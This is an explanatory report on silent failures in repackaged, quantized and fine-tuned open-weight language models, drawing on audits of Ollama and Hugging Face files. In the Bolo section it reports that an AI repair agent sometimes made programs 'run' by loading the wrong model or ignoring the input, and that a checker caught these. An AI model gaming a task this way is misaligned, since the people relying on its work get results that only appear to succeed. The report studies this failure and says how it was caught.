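# Quality control and silent failure in community-modified open-weight AI models

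## How open-weight models are modified, repackaged and shared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Meta, Google, Mistral AI and Alibaba all publish open-weight large language models (models that process and generate text). Companies and hobbyists publish altered copies, known as derivatives, on hubs, which are sites that host models for download. Hugging Face is the largest hub. The smaller Ollama library serves people who run models on their own computers with the Ollama program. Each entry on a hub is a repository, roughly a folder of files with its own web page.

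Hugging Face hosts over 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that the number of public model repositories on the site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million between January and August 2026. Many of these models are derivatives of existing ones. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count showing that Alibaba's Qwen models had 151,448 derivatives on the hub by mid-2026, with 180 to 210 more added each day.

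### What a published model consists of

The weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training, take up nearly all the space in a model's files. They do nothing on their own. A small configuration file records the model's architecture, such as the number of layers and their width. Loading software uses this file to build the model's structure, then fills in the weights.

A language model computes with numbers, so a third part, the tokenizer, cuts text into short pieces called tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. Training sets a model's weights using one such list. Another model's tokenizer can turn the same sentence into entirely different numbers, and performance "will be seriously damaged", according to Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023).

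The chat template is less familiar and causes a surprising amount of trouble. It is the rule for turning a conversation into the one continuous string that the model reads. The conversation consists of separate messages, each with a role (user, assistant, or sometimes system, for general instructions). Some templates put the speaker's name and a colon before each message, some mark both ends of the message with the role in square brackets, and others use special marker tokens that never occur in ordinary text. There is no common standard because developers had already trained important models on incompatible formats by the time anyone proposed one. A user who applies the wrong template gives the model text in a format it was not trained on.

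A model card is the page where a publisher describes a model for human readers. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* recommends that it cover intended uses, limitations, training data and test results, but cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. It is unclear how many models lack a card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models and found a card on 67 percent of them, though the shortest was only 11 characters long. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, put the share without a card higher, at over 50 percent in one passage and over 60 percent in another. The two teams worked at different times and may have defined a card differently. Both found the documentation thin. Horwitz and colleagues found that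 fewer than 15 percent of models report an accuracy figure, and Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's.

These parts usually sit in separate files. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts customers' models, asks for the configuration, the weights, an index to the weight files and the tokenizer files, with the template in a field of the tokenizer settings. The GGUF format, which llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on ordinary computers, instead packs weights and metadata into one file, according to Hugging Face's *GGUF*. A single file is convenient, but whoever makes it has to copy the tokenizer and template information into it, and a user who downloads only that file will not see what the conversion left out.

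### Ways of altering a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new and usually much smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or fiction in a certain style. It can change every weight, so the result is a new model of the same size. As the model improves on the new material, it may get worse at things it could do before.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that the publisher trains while leaving the original weights fixed. It takes little compute to train and is easy to share, but it doesn't work without its base model, which the user has to find and load alongside it.

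Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models arithmetically, most simply by averaging them, and needs no further training. Developers hope the merged model will keep the strengths of each parent. Laufer and colleagues report that merges are rarer on Hugging Face than the other kinds of derivative, though Horwitz and colleagues found them about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models.

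Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits. A model with 24 billion parameters needs about 48 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 12 at four bits, which is small enough to run on a good laptop. Quantization introduces a rounding error in nearly every weight, but most quantized models are still useful.

Refusal removal aims to stop a model from declining requests that its developer trained it to decline. Publishers usually call the result "uncensored". The technique targets behavior trained into the weights, not any filter that a company runs around the model.

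Hugging Face's metadata has four names for the relation between a derivative and its parent: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. None of them is specific to refusal removal, so a user learns of it from the repository's name, tags or card, if at all. Publishers also fill in the parent's name themselves, and fewer than 30 percent of all models on the hub name one, by Horwitz and colleagues' count. (Many of the rest may have no parent to name.)

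### From the developer to a laptop

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs traced one model from its release through modification and repackaging. Mistral AI released Mistral-Small-24B. Venice.ai, a commercial AI service, commissioned the creator of the Dolphin family of uncensored models to alter it, and the result was released as Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition. Community accounts then converted that model into GGUF and other compact formats, in 73 more repositories. Such accounts, called repackagers, convert other people's models without otherwise changing them. A user can load one of their files into Ollama or a similar program and use the model immediately.

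10a Labs reports no fault in this model, but its route is typical, and something can go wrong at every step. The developer may release a faulty template or describe the format badly. The modifier may damage the original's abilities, leave out a file, or copy the parent's test scores onto the card of a model that no longer achieves them. The repackager may compress the model too much or lose metadata in the conversion. Repackaging is often automated and done in bulk (one account that 10a Labs profiled has published more than 26,000 models), so a flaw in a conversion script can affect many files before anyone reports it.

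In 2024 the maintainers of llama.cpp found that GGUF files made before a certain fix lacked a field describing how to split text before tokenizing it. Without that field, the program fell back on a default that was wrong "in almost all cases". The fix did not change files already on the hubs. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the official Ollama library and found that 26 still lacked the field.

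Faults can also arise at the last stage, on the user's own machine. Many templates insert the token that marks the start of a sequence, and Raschka warns in *why prompt templates matter* that a later tokenizing step may silently add a second one.

Faults can also arise between two steps. DeepSeek published a coding model, deepseek-coder-6.7B, and documented the instruction format it expects. A repackager, TheBloke, converted it to GGUF, but the files included no chat template. When Patodiya ran two of them in Ollama, the program substituted a generic format. The files solved 5 and 6 of 15 easy programming tasks, and 28 of their 30 answers ran on into invented turns of conversation. Ollama's own conversions at the same two compression levels solved 14. When Patodiya supplied the right template and changed nothing else, the scores rose to 13 and 15. On a full benchmark of 164 tasks, the scores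 rose from 16 to 98 and from 18 to 101. The weights were not at fault, but a user who did not know about the template would reasonably have concluded that the model was bad at programming.

No step in this chain requires a test. To publish on Hugging Face, a person opens an account, selects files and commits them; Hugging Face's *Uploading models* suggests adding a card afterwards. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* includes an item called "Verify Functionality", but it is only advice and appears under the heading for what to do after release. Its sample test loads the model, sends one prompt and prints the reply, with a comment that this should run without errors. The publisher has to judge whether the reply makes sense. Patodiya found no record of a functional test on the hub pages or in the file metadata. Some publishers surely try their files before uploading them, but users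 cannot tell which ones do.

Chains can be longer than the one from Mistral. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found 146 derivatives over five generations. The original developer rarely makes the file that ends up on a laptop. The Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's mid-year report.

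### Five questions to ask of a model

"Broken" can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them in order.

1. Is the repository complete? It should hold every part that the software needs. Many repositories on Hugging Face contain weights and no working instructions for using them, as Li, Petrovic and Park (2026), in *Bolo*, point out.
2. Does the model load? The software has to read the files and build the model in memory, which it cannot do if, say, it does not support the architecture.
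3. Does it run? Given an input, it should return an output without an error.
4. Does it do the task? The output should be an answer that a sound copy of the same model might give.
5. Is it what the label says? The parent, the alteration, the compression level and the test scores should all be as the publisher states them.

Each of the first four depends on the one before. The fifth fits the sequence less well, because a model may work or be useless whether or not it is labelled correctly. Patodiya rebuilt five failing files from the developers' original weights and got the same numbers in every part of every file. The files were therefore labelled correctly, although they could not solve a single task.

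Faults under the first three questions usually stop the program with an error message, so the user knows to look elsewhere. Faults under the fourth and fifth are mostly silent, because the model produces text at normal speed with no sign that the text is bad. Patodiya asked one compressed coding model for a function that returns the length of a string, which takes one line. The reply had a fluent introduction, the function's opening line and a tidy description of what it would do, but not the code to do it. Someone new to the model might blame a badly written prompt.

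The line between loud and silent failures is not always clear. A missing chat template is a gap in the repository, so it belongs under the first question, but it raises no error. Hugging Face described the wrong chat format as "a silent error" as early as 2023. Warnings fall somewhere in between. llama.cpp warns of degraded quality when a file lacks the text-splitting field, but of the 26 files without it in Patodiya's sample, 14 worked and 12 scored badly. Patodiya could not establish that the missing field caused the bad scores.

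### What a fault rate counts

Patodiya called a file non-functional if it scored almost nothing on the 15-task screen, where higher-precision copies of the same model did well, and then solved fewer than 10 percent of the 164 benchmark tasks. Seven of the 305 files (2.3 percent) met that definition. All seven were heavily compressed files of small models, and the failure rate within that group was 14.6 percent. The 305 files are copies of only 35 model variants at different compression levels, and the seven failures came from three of those variants, or 8.6 percent. Patodiya prefers the rate by variant because several bad files of one model are hardly independent events, but with so few variants the uncertainty is wide (roughly 3 to 22 percent).

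Counting repositories can also give a misleading number of faults. One repository may hold a dozen files, of which only one is bad. Patodiya found that three Hugging Face uploads contained the same weights as one failing file from the Ollama library, so a count of repositories would record one fault as several. 10a Labs notes that its figures are for repositories, not distinct sets of weights.

A failure rate measured per download reflects what users encounter better than one measured per repository, and the two can differ widely. On Hugging Face, 1.5 percent of repositories account for 99.2 percent of all downloads, and 85.6 percent have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to The AI Wire. If every repository outside the top 1.5 percent were broken, fewer than one download in a hundred would be affected. Li and colleagues tested only models with above-average downloads, so their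 results provide little evidence about the less popular models, which include most community derivatives.

Downloads are a rough measure. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts requests to certain files, including requests that fetch only a header. It counts every GGUF file separately, so copying a repository of twelve GGUF files registers as twelve downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face traffic since 2020, used a more precise measure than these raw counts. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all-time downloads. Many of these do not hold conversations, and one of the most heavily used only converts sentences into numbers for search. A download-weighted failure rate for the whole hub would therefore be a poor guide to the chat models that people fine-tune, merge and uncensor. No known census measures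 functional failure across those derivatives as a whole by any of these units.

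## Incomplete repositories and models that do not run

A repository is incomplete if it lacks something the software needs to run the model and does not tell the user where to find it. The missing part may be the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer or a dependency (a separate software package that the model's code relies on). For an adapter, it may be the base model, if the publisher never named one.

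A repository can hold every expected file and still not contain the whole model. The technical blogger jifengwu2k (2026) explains in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that the configuration file lists settings but does not fully define the model's computation. The weight files contain named blocks of numbers, and the names mean nothing without code to interpret them. That code is often in Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains and users install separately. Whether a model runs therefore depends partly on software that its publisher does not control and may change after the upload.

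A model that fails to run may be defective, or it may be sound but lack working instructions. One way to tell is whether it would fail on every machine. An empty weights file fails everywhere, but a model that needs an unlisted package works once someone installs the package. Missing instructions don't imply a bad model. *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026) cites a Microsoft language model from the DeBERTa family whose card has no usage example. The model is very popular, so many people have evidently worked out how to run it.

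### Popular models and the standard interface

Li and colleagues ran the largest of the tests described here as part of Bolo, their project to build a collection of models known to run. In February 2026 they gathered records of 2,250,578 models from Hugging Face. The Transformers library supports 810,572 of these through a standard interface called a pipeline. The user names a model and a task, such as image classification, and the library loads and connects the parts.

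Li and colleagues kept only models with more than 48,754 downloads, the average among models downloaded at least once. They also excluded models larger than 16 gigabytes and models that require an agreement with an outside service. This left 5,444 models that the standard interface supports, across 22 tasks. For each one, they copied the sample program and package list from Hugging Face's official documentation and ran the program on a graphics processor (GPU).

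On average across the tasks, 69.3 percent of the models ran, meaning the program finished without an error. This average weights every task equally, regardless of how many models it has, so the share of all 5,444 models that ran may be somewhat different.

The researchers then tried to fix the failures in stages. They first used the error messages for each task to identify and install missing packages, which raised the average to 88 percent. Next, an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as reading files and rerunning a program, edited the programs that still failed. This raised the average to 96.1 percent. For each remaining model, the agent wrote a new program from the model's files and description, which brought the average to 97.3 percent.

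None of these steps changed the weights. The failure rate started at 30.7%. Installing packages cut it by 18.7 percentage points, and the agent cut it by another 9.3. About nine-tenths of the failures therefore had a cause outside the weights, such as a missing package, an outdated instruction or the wrong model class (the library code that builds the model).

An agent told to make a program run may do so in a way that defeats the purpose, such as by loading a different model or writing a program that ignores the input and prints meaningless text. Li and colleagues built a checker that reads each program's code to check whether it loads the right model, computes something from the input and returns the result. It flagged 91 of 481 repaired programs. A human expert confirmed 67 of these and cleared the other 24, so about one repaired program in seven ran without doing the task. Removing all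 91 lowers the average only to 95.6 percent, so the conclusion about the weights holds.

This conclusion covers only whether the models run. Li and colleagues plan to compare the models' outputs with expected results but have not yet done so, which means a model that runs but gives useless answers would have passed.

The starting figure of 69.3 percent is also not a rate of bad uploads, because the test used Hugging Face's general instructions for each task instead of those on each model's card. A model would have counted as a failure even if its card listed the extra package it needed. But the agent sometimes repaired a repository that really was incomplete, for instance by supplying missing configuration values, so the final figure leaves out some defects. Probably no more than 12 percent of these popular models, the share that failed with the packages installed, have a missing or damaged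 file that prevents them from running.

Li and colleagues write in their introduction that a majority of models are not runnable, but their own measurement does not support this for popular models within the standard interface. It may be true of the hub as a whole, but only in the sense that most models fall outside that interface. Even in object detection, a common task, Transformers supports only 3,163 of 5,293 models.

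For popular models outside the interface, the agent had to write every program from scratch. Its programs ran for 97.3 percent of the 1,353 models that are labeled as Transformers models but have no clear or supported task. The figure is 88.5 percent without the programs that the checker flagged, some of them wrongly. For the 1,581 models built for other libraries, which the checker did not cover, the figure is 86.1 percent. Neither group has a baseline figure, because there was no standard program to try.

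The results provide little evidence about the models that people most often fine-tune into chatbots and uncensor. Li and colleagues excluded models over 16 gigabytes, reasoning that specialized programs such as vLLM already support large models well. At 16 bits per weight, that limit corresponds to about 8 billion parameters. The sample included some small text-generation models, but the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and its uncensored derivative would have been too big.

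### A sample of community fine-tunes

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (Salman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers less prominent models. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models that classify texts as spam or legitimate messages, and found mostly fine-tuned versions of small language models such as BERT. They list 33 models and could run 11. The main text attributes the other 22 failures to missing files or configuration errors, but an appendix gives a reason for each model, and these reasons are more varied. They can be grouped as follows.

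| Reason for exclusion | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or empty part | 7 | no weights file; a weights file of zero bytes; no configuration file; an unpublished preprocessing program |
| Damaged or inconsistent contents | 5 | weights corrupted during upload; invalid numbers among the weights; a vocabulary of the wrong size |
| Incompatibility with the researchers' software or hardware | 5 | a layer that works only on a GPU; an obsolete package; an old file format |
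| Unsuitability for the test | 3 | three categories instead of two; training on transliterated Hindi |
| No longer available | 2 | a deleted or private repository |

Only the 12 models with missing or damaged parts would clearly fail on any machine. A model that sorts messages into three categories may work well for someone who wants three. The 12 make up 36 percent of the 33 models, or 43 percent if the unsuitable and unavailable ones are left out. Both rates are high, but well below the two-thirds that the headline count suggests.

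The breakdown of reasons for exclusion deserves less confidence than the count. The account names of 21 of the 22 excluded models each begin with a different letter, in order from c to w, and nearly all are common first names. Real accounts would be unlikely to follow that pattern, so the names may be placeholders. The individual reasons need checking against the hub before anyone relies on them.

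The sample is also small and specialized. Even if the 33 models were a random draw from a larger population, the share of that population that fails to run could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. The models also came from a search for one narrow task, and they are classifiers, not chat models. Still, the comparison with Bolo is suggestive, because Li and colleagues tested models with tens of thousands of downloads. Users would soon complain about an empty weights file in a popular model, but one in an obscure model can go unfixed for years.

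Here too, a model could run and still be of little use. On a test set with equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, one of the 11 working models caught only 27 percent of the spam.

### Example code on model cards

Many users start by copying the example code on the model card, which Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* recommends that publishers include. In *Understanding the Executability of Example Code in Hugging Face Model Cards*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that this code failed in 66 percent of the 291 model cards they tested.

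Yao and colleagues traced the failures to three main causes. Some cards did not list the packages, or the package versions, that the code needs. Some code relied on the user's machine being set up in ways that were not described on the card. Other code was correct when it was written but stopped working after the libraries changed. Failures were more common for larger models, and especially for speech, vision, multimodal and generative tasks.

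Two-thirds is about twice the failure rate that Li and colleagues found, but the two teams tested different things. Li and colleagues used one current program per task from a company that maintains the library. Yao and colleagues used the snippet each publisher had written, and few publishers are likely to update an old model card when a library changes. None of the three causes is a fault in the weights, so a failed snippet is weak evidence about the model, though it is good evidence that the instructions are inadequate. Still, failures rose with model size, which suggests that the large models missing from Bolo would not do better by this measure.

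Shared code of other kinds often fails too. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites one study in which only 25 percent of files in the R programming language ran at the first attempt, and another in which over 90 percent of published notebooks (documents that combine code and text) did not list their dependencies. According to *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), 39 percent of papers that introduce safety tests for language models provide code that runs without changes. These studies used different procedures, so their rates can't be compared precisely with those for models, but they give no reason to think model publishers are unusually careless. In *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023), the 12 engineers interviewed found models from hubs easier to adopt than models from ordinary code repositories, although they complained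 of missing information.

### What users report

Developers and users also report problems on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and their reports show what goes wrong outside researchers' tests. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, reviewed 5,302 reports on the official pages for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. They confirmed 705 failures, all from before late April 2025. In 431 of these the program crashed, and in 239 it produced wrong or poor output. In the rest it froze or ran slowly.

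Most of the failures came from the user's setup. Incompatible packages, insufficient memory and other problems with the computing environment caused 320 of them, and users' settings or code caused about 180. Only 17 came from a corrupted file. However, these were the original developers' models, and a large company is more likely than a hobbyist to notice that it has uploaded a damaged file. The figures are also shares of complaints, not failure rates, because no one knows how many people used the same models without trouble.

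Missing files appear more often in a study of software built on existing models. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) examined 840 reports from 31 such projects and identified 915 difficulties. Missing model or configuration files accounted for 37 of them and missing or unsupported packages for 27. Another 42 were conflicts, for example between two packages or between a package and the operating system. Some or all of the missing files may have been available on a hub, since a project can lose or omit a file that the model's publisher supplied. Reports about models took an average of 40 days to resolve, compared with 26 for other reports in the same projects.

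Such counts probably understate missing packages. *ReproRepo* (2026), which used AI agents to look for problems in research code, describes several training programs that needed a package absent from the installation list. Anyone who followed the instructions would have hit an error immediately, but no user had reported it. *ReproRepo* suggests that users probably install the missing package and move on. They cannot fix missing weights that way, so user reports may be a better guide to how often weights are missing.

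### From "did not run" to "broken"

Whether a model runs can depend on the software, the hardware and the researcher's effort as well as on the model's files. Li and colleagues used version 5.3.0 of Transformers, and a model that failed with it may have run on the version its publisher used. In the spam study, one model failed because its file format was too old for current software. That may be as bad as a damaged file for someone who wants to use the model today, but it does not show that the publisher uploaded a defective model.

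Evidence that a model is broken is much stronger if researchers can identify the defect, such as a missing file or a checksum (a number computed from a file to detect changes) that does not match. It also helps if a similar model ran in the same setup. Salman and colleagues had 11 models that ran, so their whole setup was probably not at fault, but it could still have conflicted with a particular model. A count of failures without error messages or software versions is evidence only that the models were hard to use.

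Successful loading also doesn't prove that a repository is complete. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) tested AI agents that set up research code on a new machine. Their setups often passed simple checks, with the packages installed and the GPU visible, but the repository's training or inference programs still failed. Some missing parts cause a failure only when the program reaches the step that uses them.

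A software mismatch does not always cause a crash. Yu and colleagues traced 149 crashes and 67 cases of wrong or poor output to incompatible packages and related conflicts. Faults in the tokenizer and other text-processing code produced bad output in 41 cases and crashes in only 10. A model may therefore write gibberish because of the wrong library version, even if its weights are good.

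## Compressed models that run but do not work

A compressed model can load without an error and produce text at normal speed, yet fail every task a user gives it. Researchers have counted such failures more carefully for compression than for any other modification. When they have traced the cause, the file has usually contained exactly what the conversion software was supposed to write.

### How quantization works

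Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. The software makes a separate list for each small block of weights, because a single list would fit few of a model's weights well.

A block might contain six weights: −0.30, −0.05, 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.90. At two bits per weight, each weight can take one of four values. The simplest method spaces these values evenly between the smallest weight and the largest. The range is 1.20, so the step is 0.40 and the four values are −0.30, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. For each weight, the software stores a code from 0 to 3 that stands for the nearest value. It stores the starting point (−0.30) and the step, known as the scale, only once for the block. To run the model, it multiplies each code by the scale and adds the starting point.

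The four weights from −0.05 to 0.20 all round to 0.10, which erases the differences between them. This happens because the large weight stretched the scale for the whole block. Four bits would allow 16 values and shrink the step to 0.08, which is why four-bit models usually lose much less quality. The two-bit format Q2_K uses blocks of 16 weights and takes about 2.6 bits per weight, including the shared numbers.

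*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the software searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error in the block. The values therefore don't have to run from the smallest weight to the largest. The scale it chooses depends on how it counts errors. Each weight multiplies an incoming number, called an activation, so an error in a weight does little harm if its activations are nearly always close to zero.

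Calibration makes use of this. The person converting the model first runs the original on some sample text and records how large the activations at each weight tend to be. These statistics form the importance matrix. The software then minimizes the sum of importance × (original weight − stored weight)² over the block. Suppose that in the sample text the 0.90 weight has one-hundredth the importance of the others. A scale of 0.16 now beats the scale of 0.40:

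| Original weight | Importance | Stored value, scale 0.40 | Stored value, scale 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 1 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| −0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

If every error counts equally, the larger scale is far better, with a total squared error of 0.035 against 0.528. When errors are weighted by the importance figures, the smaller scale is better, with 0.015 against 0.035. It gets the large weight badly wrong but keeps more of the detail in the weights that matter. The smaller scale is a poor choice if users later give the model text in which the large weight matters. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a conversion guide from the team that develops the Qwen models, therefore recommends sample text that resembles the intended use.

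A file's name gives its compression level but not every setting used to make it. In Q3_K_M, the 3 is the nominal number of bits, and the M (for medium, between S and L) indicates how much extra precision the more sensitive parts of the model get. The name doesn't show whether the converter used an importance matrix. In Qwen's own examples, calibrated and uncalibrated files get the same kind of name.

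### The Ollama audit

Patodiya's audit, published in September 2026 and revised in October, covers 305 files from 15 model lines in the official Ollama library. These are all the library's files that contain an instruction-following model able to write code, have a tag stating the compression level, and are no larger than 8 gigabytes. Patodiya added 22 files from the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face.

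The seven non-functional files each solved at most 6 of the 164 benchmark tasks. They come from three models:

| Model | Files that failed | Independent conversions at similar levels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Q2_K, Q3_K_S, Q3_K_M, Q3_K_L | 8 to 14 of the 15 easy tasks |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | Q2_K | 6 of 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | one two-bit and one three-bit file | 0 and 3 of 15 |

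The files failed in different ways. The two-bit Qwen file generated text until it hit the length limit on every task. Some files repeated short fragments, and others restated the problem in fluent prose without writing the program. The Qwen model also failed abruptly, scoring zero at four adjacent compression levels but performing normally at four bits. The Llama model got gradually worse as compression increased.

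The rate by file is 2.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 4.7 percent. The rate by variant is 8.6 percent, with an interval of 3 to 22 percent. The interval by file is narrower only because its calculation treats each file as a separate trial.

The rate by file also depends on how many compression levels the library offers, and newer lines such as Gemma 3 come in only a few. If Ollama deleted half of its high-precision files, the rate would go up even though no model had changed. The rate by variant is a better summary because it is less sensitive to such choices. However, it measures how often a model has at least one useless file, not how likely a user is to download one.

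Most users are probably less likely to meet these failures than either rate suggests. None of the seven failures was a four-bit file, and Ollama often supplies a four-bit file, Q4_K_M, when the user doesn't name a compression level. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) confirmed this default for Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in *Saying, Not Knowing*.

The rates come from testing an official library on Python programming, so they are not estimates for community fine-tunes, merges or uncensored models. A file would have passed if it wrote good code but bad French, or if it had become noticeably worse but not useless. The first version of the audit lists three more official files whose scores were only 20 to 60 percent of those of higher-precision copies of the same model.

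The 22 community files are too few to establish how often such files have unusable weights. Twenty worked as they came and the other two worked once Patodiya corrected the chat template, so none had unusable weights. Even in a random sample of that size, finding no failures would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 15 percent. Patodiya instead chose files from popular repositories, where someone would probably have complained about a useless one.

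### A correct file from a poor recipe

The first version of the audit called five of the seven files defective, the four Qwen files and the Phi file. Patodiya reasoned that if another publisher's conversion of the same model at the same compression level works, the model can tolerate that much compression, so the fault must be in Ollama's file. The four Qwen failures looked like the result of "one bad conversion batch". Other publishers' versions of the two Llama files also failed, so the audit did not call those two defective.

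The revised version withdraws that explanation because Patodiya's rebuilds from the original weights matched all five files exactly. This rules out a damaged upload or a conversion that went wrong partway through. Ollama's files don't work because the standard procedure itself produces non-working files for those models.

The mistake was to assume that two files with the same compression level in their names had been made the same way. If a plain conversion reproduces Ollama's file exactly, a working file at the same level must have been made differently. In the first version, an independent two-bit copy of the Qwen model solved 14 of the 15 easy tasks, while an independent three-bit copy solved only 8. This already suggested that the number of bits was not all that mattered.

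Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved none of the 164 benchmark tasks when converted to the lowest level, Q2_K, without calibration. When Patodiya tested calibrated conversions with the same number of bits per weight, they solved between 106 and 113 tasks, about two-thirds of the benchmark.

An uncalibrated file can still work. The same plain recipe left the smaller model in the family, with 1.5 billion parameters, in working order, which is surprising because compression usually damages smaller models more. The 3-billion-parameter model is unusually sensitive to plain rounding, and the audit does not establish why. This makes a repackager's work harder, because a recipe that works on one model in a family can fail on the next larger one.

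The evidence on the other two models is weaker. Another publisher's two-bit copy of Phi-3.5-mini solved 6 of the 15 easy tasks, so a different recipe seems to help, but the model still writes code poorly. Llama-3.2-1B did badly no matter who converted it, and a model that small may not have enough spare capacity for compression to two or three bits. A better recipe might still work, but nobody has demonstrated one.

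The fix depends on whether the file is corrupted or the conversion recipe was bad. A corrupted file differs from what the conversion should have produced, so downloading it again or repeating the conversion may help. If the recipe was bad, a second download brings the same useless file, and repeating the same steps produces another. A matching checksum shows only that the file arrived as it was sent, so it can't rule out a bad recipe or corruption that happened before the upload.

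It is often difficult to tell the two apart by rebuilding the file, because publishers seldom record enough about how they made it. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded the full build environment, including the compiler and its settings. They then tried to rebuild files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the information on the model cards, they could not reproduce any Q4_K_M file. After they supplied a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision of each part, 7 of 8 files matched exactly.

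Liu and Tsai also had to use the publishers' own importance matrices, because a recomputed one did not match. Patodiya's five files were probably easier to rebuild because a plain conversion has no importance matrix. A mismatch in a rebuilt file doesn't necessarily indicate damage. The compiler setting that Liu and Tsai studied changed the stored weights but raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by only 0.06 percent.

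Qwen's guide says the team usually publishes versions at four, five, six and eight bits, but sometimes leaves one out because a particular mixture "just does not work". It adds that others in the community may have had more success. According to the guide, llama.cpp's conversion program prints a warning when someone makes a one-bit or two-bit file without an importance matrix. People who later download the file do not see that warning. Three of the four failing Qwen files were three-bit, so the warning the guide describes would not have applied to them.

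### Failures on a vocabulary test

Singh and colleagues found similar failures with a test that involves no programming. They took 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters, 13 from Ollama's own library and 14 from Unsloth, a company that publishes converted models on Hugging Face. They tested each at several compression levels on 429 rare English words. One task was to write three sentences containing a given word, and the other was to define the word.

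The two-bit files of Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-3 and Phi-3.5, all from Ollama's library, were unusable. Each lost over 97 percent of its original score on both tasks. The researchers read all 1,287 outputs that the two-bit Qwen file produced for the sentence task and found only strings of digits and fragments of mixed scripts. Its perplexity on a standard text was 21,797, compared with 9.04 before compression. The two-bit files that still worked had perplexities between 11 and 46.

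This is good evidence that the failures in Patodiya's audit were not caused by its coding tasks. Phi-3.5 failed in both studies. Patodiya tested the Coder version of Qwen, while Singh and colleagues tested the general version. Patodiya also cites a March 2025 llama.cpp discussion in which a user reported gibberish from a two-bit Qwen2.5-3B file.

Singh and colleagues could not tell from the outputs alone whether the conversion had gone wrong or the models could not work when compressed to 2.6 bits per weight. Patodiya's calibration result suggests a third possibility for the Qwen model, that the conversion was correct but the recipe was unsuitable. No one appears to have repeated that experiment on the general version.

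All three failures came from Ollama, but Unsloth's 14 files were of different models, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the publishers. Singh and colleagues' tests of both publishers' versions of Llama-3.2-1B allow a fairer comparison. At two bits, Ollama's copy lost 61 percent of the definitions it had originally got right, and Unsloth's lost 44 percent. But at 16 bits, before compression, only 63 of the two copies' 429 definitions matched word for word, so some of the gap may not be due to quantization.

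Outright collapse was less common than partial damage. Seven models under 2 billion parameters had a two-bit version, and all seven lost between 20 and 67 percent of their definitions in that version, but most could still use the words in sentences. The original version of a one-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The two-bit copy responded that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, then wrote a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". A model damaged in this way would pass a quick check for fluency.

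Larger models tended to lose less. Most models with about 3 billion parameters or more kept nearly all their definitions even at two bits, though the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini lost 43 percent of its definitions. The ordinary four-bit version, Q4_K_M, caused no clear loss in any model with at least a billion parameters. These results cover only English vocabulary, and other abilities may degrade at milder compression.

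Perplexity immediately showed that the Qwen file had collapsed, but it was a poor measure of partial damage. At two bits, it rose by similar amounts in the Granite model (48 percent) and Qwen2.5-7B (45 percent), yet the Granite model lost 44 percent of its definitions and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4 percent. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so rare words barely affect it.

Singh and colleagues cite research that may explain why some models collapse suddenly. In milder cases, the network still computes normally, but rounding errors add noise. In severe cases, parts of the network stop working, and restoring clean values partway through does not recover the right answer. That fits the two older Phi models, which lost no more than 4 percent of their definitions at Q3_K_M and nearly all of them at Q2_K. Qwen2.5-3B had an intermediate stage at Q3_K_M, where it still wrote fluent English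 but had lost almost half its definitions.

Neither study tested community derivatives of the models that failed, but there is some reason to expect the same weakness in them. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was extensively trained further from the Qwen2.5 line, and it fails at two bits much as the general model does. A hobbyist's fine-tune would normally change the weights far less. A repackager who applies the plain recipe to such a model may well get another useless file, though this is a guess.

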